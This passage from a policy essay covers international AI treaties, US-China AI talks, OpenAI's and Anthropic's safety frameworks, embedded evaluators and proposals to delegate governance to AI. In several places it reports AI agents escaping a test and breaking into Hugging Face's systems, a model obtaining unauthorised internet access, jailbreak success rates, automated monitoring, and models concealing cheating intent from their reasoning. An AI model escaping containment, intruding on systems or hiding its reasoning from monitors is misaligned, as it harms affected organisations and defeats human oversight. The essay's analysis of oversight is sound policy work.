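The objection that no such treaty would work is partly about what governments want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Whether two governments are in the same position depends on how they judge the danger.

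Suppose a government believes that building superintelligence has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss *C*, and will otherwise give it an advantage *A*. If its rival has stopped, the government gains by continuing alone only when (1 − *q*)*A* > *qC*. If it puts *q* at 10 percent, it should stop as long as it considers the catastrophe more than nine times as bad as the advantage is good. It would then have reason to continue only if it feared that its rival was cheating, and good inspectors could calm that fear. But if it puts *q* at 0.1 percent, it should stop only if it considers the catastrophe more than 999 times as bad. Otherwise, it would continue even if inspectors proved that its rival had stopped.

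Inspection can therefore provide assurance, but it cannot make governments want to stop. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government wants to yet. They expect governments to agree "once they understand AI risks better", a prediction very close to the one the consultants of 1946 made about atomic energy. Their case is somewhat stronger than the consultants' was, because a state that built an atomic bomb could expect to survive. If the MIRI researchers are right, a state that built superintelligence would destroy itself as well as others. But many experts think the danger is much smaller, and no experiment can settle the question before someone builds superintelligence.

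In the meantime, they propose starting with less demanding measures, such as exchanging information, and adding restrictions as support grows. This is closer to the small steps Lilienthal came to prefer, but it also gives companies more time to improve their methods, which could make the eventual limits harder to enforce.

Another objection is that the treaty would put dangerous power in a few hands. Chips would be kept at a small number of monitored sites, and officials would track scientists. Scher and colleagues agree that a government could abuse this, and they suggest narrow mandates, openness and shared control as safeguards. They mainly reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence. This comparison depends on their forecast. If superintelligence is fifty years away, the treaty would introduce surveillance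 now to prevent a concentration of power that might never come.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the statement, reports 1,224 signatures and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman, still OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

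Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees wanted these tools in case slowing down ever became necessary. People who disagree about the danger can all support that because it postpones the choice that divides them, which helps to explain the number of signatures. Engineers could build a reliable way to check what chips are doing even if no one has agreed when to use it or who would give the order.

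The request is still sensible, because governments that decided to slow down in an emergency could not invent an inspection system in a month. But once such tools exist, they favor some companies over others. A company that fears a pause has reason to oppose them, and one that is behind may call for a pause to catch up.

### What the United Nations has started

The United Nations has set up an advisory body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from every region, serve for three years and take no instructions from governments or companies. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. One of its chairs, the computer scientist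 Yoshua Bengio, added that scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

The warning is fair, but a government can't use it to decide how much to restrict AI when the evidence is incomplete. The panel leaves that decision to politicians because its role is scientific rather than regulatory (Engadget, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*). A fuller report is due in 2027.

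An international expert body may be most useful to countries that cannot judge the technology for themselves. A UN report found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Without such a body, their governments would have to rely on AI companies or on the American and Chinese governments.

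Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country had an equal seat. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals had sent written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that only governments put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first.

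That difference matters for any treaty, because a government that mainly wants more computing power for its own hospitals and firms will see a limit on chips as a loss unless it gets something in return. The ozone treaty dealt with a similar conflict by paying for substitutes. The MIRI researchers would offer member countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. No such bargain was possible at the Geneva meeting, which had no fund to distribute and no controls to tighten in response to the panel's findings.

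### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun separate talks. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides used different names for both. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American text about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for all AI, and a Chinese text about an "AI Dialogue". The difference did no harm here, but the parties to a treaty restricting superintelligence would have to agree on what the word means.

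The announcement did not say when the channel would start, which incidents the two sides would report, or what they would share (InfoCom, 2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could trigger use of the channel. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report such cases, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

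Technical staff could run this channel and help write the threshold, but they could not decide whether a government should admit an accident that also revealed what its systems could do. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry by mistake, a prompt warning might prevent retaliation, but it would also reveal to Beijing which weakness the agent had found.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Shared tests would be a good task for experts, since both governments benefit if neither releases a model it has misunderstood. This resembles Mitrany's approach. The experts would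 have to leave out tests that showed a rival how to build a better weapon.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

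The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the new agreement as separate from the competition over AI. The agreement requires little of either government, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is literally involved. Neither government can check the other's compliance.

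On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they also give Beijing a reason to hide the chips it has. The MIRI draft would require China to declare all its larger groups of chips within 120 days, including any smuggled ones. China would be unlikely to comply unless Washington first promised not to use the register to find and punish the suppliers.

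## Who decides today whether an AI system is safe enough to build or release?

People inside a few companies already decide which AI systems are safe enough to train and sell, while governments are still discussing agreements. They follow safety frameworks that the companies wrote for themselves. Outside evaluators now see some of the evidence, and officials in Brussels and some American states have some power over the outcome.

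### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could cause severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's staff set two thresholds for each ability. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing kind of attack much easier, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat.

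Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They can add slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by hired specialists. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before anyone outside the company can use it. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the standard those safeguards should meet.

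An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. No number defines "sufficiently", so the group uses test scores but must also exercise its own judgement. OpenAI has left room for what Oakeshott called practical knowledge. But the group only advises, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can act without the group. The board of directors can reverse that decision. Strictly speaking, this is not technocracy, because the person who decides holds his position through a corporate board and not because of what he knows about computer security.

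OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. If every developer adopted this clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

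### Astra and the word "halt"

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

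OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and continued the rest. Whether that counts as a halt depends on how one reads the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified a Critical standard, not until it has shown that its safeguards meet one. OpenAI could defensibly argue that its new list of controls was such a standard, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it and benefited from the interpretation, and no outsider had the authority to insist on a stricter interpretation.

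A separate accident had already slowed OpenAI down. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

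OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classed Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, staff built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI could have argued for the lower rating, but it chose the more cautious reading.

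OpenAI then judged its own safeguards sufficient. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests that used tricks to get round its training, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. The real risk should be lower, because other programs also screen requests and OpenAI initially gave the advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. But no test could establish how much remaining risk was acceptable in return for helping defenders, and OpenAI decided this on behalf of the hospitals and banks that might be attacked.

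Critical models do help defenders. On 5 November OpenAI released a second one, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker had begun to release repairs. The Critical rating had first led OpenAI to pause some of its work, but within three months the company was selling a product with that rating to selected buyers.

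In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it, and two weeks later OpenAI classified Astra under the old definition. Since then it has added requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. The company now also uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

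OpenAI has held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet these standards. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got limited internet access through a misconfigured network on 20 September, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Delays like these cost the company money, so the rules are more than publicity.

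### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. The new version of the policy does not commit it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

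A good argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, the less careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence over them. But the same argument could have been made in 2023. Competition was much stronger by 2026, and a company most needs a binding promise when competition is strong.

The reasoning about ministers and reactors also applies to a company that has pledged to pause when a model is dangerous. The company will keep its pledge only if it expects the pause to last less than *R*/*k* weeks, where *R* is the cost of breaking the pledge and *k* is the weekly cost of pausing. Suppose breaking the pledge would cost $400 million in lost trust. If pausing costs $50 million a week, the limit is eight weeks. If stronger competition raises that to $200 million a week, the limit falls to two. Such pledges can therefore produce short pauses, but they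 are least reliable when a dangerous model needs a long one.

Companies need to be able to revise their rules because they wrote the early ones for systems that did not yet exist. A regulator that wants more freedom usually has to persuade a legislature, whereas Anthropic needed only its own approval to give itself more. An outside body could let companies correct bad thresholds but refuse changes that merely suited them.

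### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit them and give them "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

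OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit in which Transluce staff will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

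In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the staff's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

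An evaluator who speaks only to approved employees could confirm everything they say and still miss the problem, like the nuclear inspectors who saw only Iraq's declared buildings before 1991. Nothing suggests that OpenAI is running a secret programme, as Iraq was, but evaluators are also supposed to find problems that the company hasn't noticed.

Apollo's publication terms are better than its access to OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how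 the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether Apollo found no problems or was unable to check.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI linked the programme not to that pledge but to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside assessments, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. In two months, OpenAI went from promising almost the same access as an employee has to offering much narrower terms. The evaluators can embarrass the company, but its chief executive still decides whether to release a model.

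### What officials can enforce

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training at a tenth of that level, but the Act allows it and requires the developer to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is safe despite the amount of computation, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. A panel of independent scientists can also warn the Commission about a dangerous model below the threshold.

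This is delegation in the full sense. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the European Parliament or the member governments can block the change. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw one from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. But the act mainly concerns models that companies offer in Europe. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased, and a company might use such a model internally in the United States for months before European officials had any say.

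California has made the companies' own frameworks enforceable. Under a law in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a framework and follow it. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

California and Illinois have also turned to outside audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the results match its public statements. Judging whether a safeguard "sufficiently" reduced a risk is harder if the company also wrote the standard. Financial auditors avoid much of this difficulty because they apply accounting rules that their clients did not write.

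In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal documents that no invited evaluator would see. But it usually comes after the harm, which is too late for the catastrophes the frameworks are meant to prevent.

### Are these technical decisions?

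Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how companies can remove a choice from public challenge by building it into a technical standard. They compared four older technologies, including spam filters. Filtering improved greatly, which could leave users better off day to day, but people lost most of their organised ability to challenge the rules about which messages reach an inbox.

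Gamba and colleagues see the same pattern forming around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Anthropic released it in 2024 and later gave it to a foundation whose governing board consists of technology providers. User groups have no formal standing there. The researchers accept that other explanations fit parts of their cases. Spam filtering, for example, also improved because engineers built better filters. They think the public can still influence the new standard because it is young.

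The charge of depoliticisation fits the safety frameworks in some respects. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers, because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and other measures. Under that definition, a model that swung a national election without killing anyone or causing enormous economic damage would not count as causing severe harm. A definition that looks technical therefore determines which dangers can delay a release.

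Publication, however, gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to, which private judgement alone would not. Because OpenAI had put the word "halt" in a public document, outsiders could ask in August whether it had halted.

In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) argues that AI policy is too complex and contested for governments to treat as a technical project, and that they should deliberate about it instead. He also warns of "regulatory gifting", in which governments that rely on self-regulation reshape the regulator's role to suit the companies.

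The usual reply is that elected bodies are too slow and know too little. Pournaras and colleagues describe parliaments and regulators as struggling to keep up with technologies that advance faster than the law. In August 2026 OpenAI's staff reached a conclusion about Astra one night and announced new controls the next day. A legislature could not have acted that quickly, and it would have had no better way to judge the test results.

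This is a good reason to let specialists act first in an emergency, but it does not entitle them to write the thresholds alone. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, more than two and a half years before it had to decide whether Astra was Critical. In that time a legislature could have held hearings, hired its own computer security experts, and decided who should approve the release of such a model. Elected bodies are often slow because they have not started work, and they can wait more easily when companies are willing to write their own rules.

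### Should AI systems govern AI?

AI systems might do some of the governing if human institutions are too slow. OpenAI has already delegated part of its monitoring to automated systems. Small programs inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts employees, who still decide whether the work continues. They are expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

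Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in American administrative law. Congress has long given power to agencies that know more than it does but may drift from their purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when delegating a question of great importance. Agencies must publish proposed rules and consider public comments. Judges who cannot tell whether an agency chose the right limit on a chemical can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave reasons.

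Caputo suggests that an AI system could propose the threshold at which a company must test a model thoroughly. People would first tell the system which harms to prevent and how cautious to be. It would then examine the evidence, respond to public comments and explain its proposal. An accountable official would accept or reject the proposal. Caputo suggests that some choices, such as the most critical risk thresholds and the military's use of autonomous AI, may have to remain with people or under their close supervision.

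The weak point is giving reasons. American courts require an agency to give its true reasons, not a justification it invents afterwards. An AI system can write a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that researchers who examine a model's internal workings and written reasoning may eventually learn more about its motives than judges can learn about an official's. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a model is harder to catch if it leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning. Apollo's evaluators are only now investigating whether such reasoning would be detectable.

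The difficulty grows with the gap in ability. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that political theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. He tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements, such as being accountable and open to correction, and finds structural failures in four. He thinks better institutions might repair two of these, by limiting the authority's scope and by making the arrangement more resilient. The other two are that citizens could not follow the authority's reasons and could not effectively challenge a power that would always outmatch them, and he sees no institutional solution to either.

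Rost also argues that the usual checks would begin to fail together, as voters do when they all read the same misleading newspapers. If a court, a legislature and an auditor each miss one bad decision in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but perhaps one in ten if they all depend on the AI's own explanation. His case is hypothetical, and today's systems are much less capable than the authority he imagines, but three human institutions could already make the same mistake by relying on one model's summary of the evidence.

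Some citizens might accept such an arrangement. The political scientists Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani surveyed people in nine European democracies and found a sizeable group who favoured a larger role for experts in political decisions. They asked about human experts, whom a government can question and replace. Whether the same people would trust an AI system may depend on whether they could take the power back. Dahl's warning about delegation that becomes a loss of control is especially relevant here. If a parliament let an AI system set safety limits for ten years and dismissed the analysts who used to do the work, it would have to rely on the system's own advice about whether to renew its mandate.
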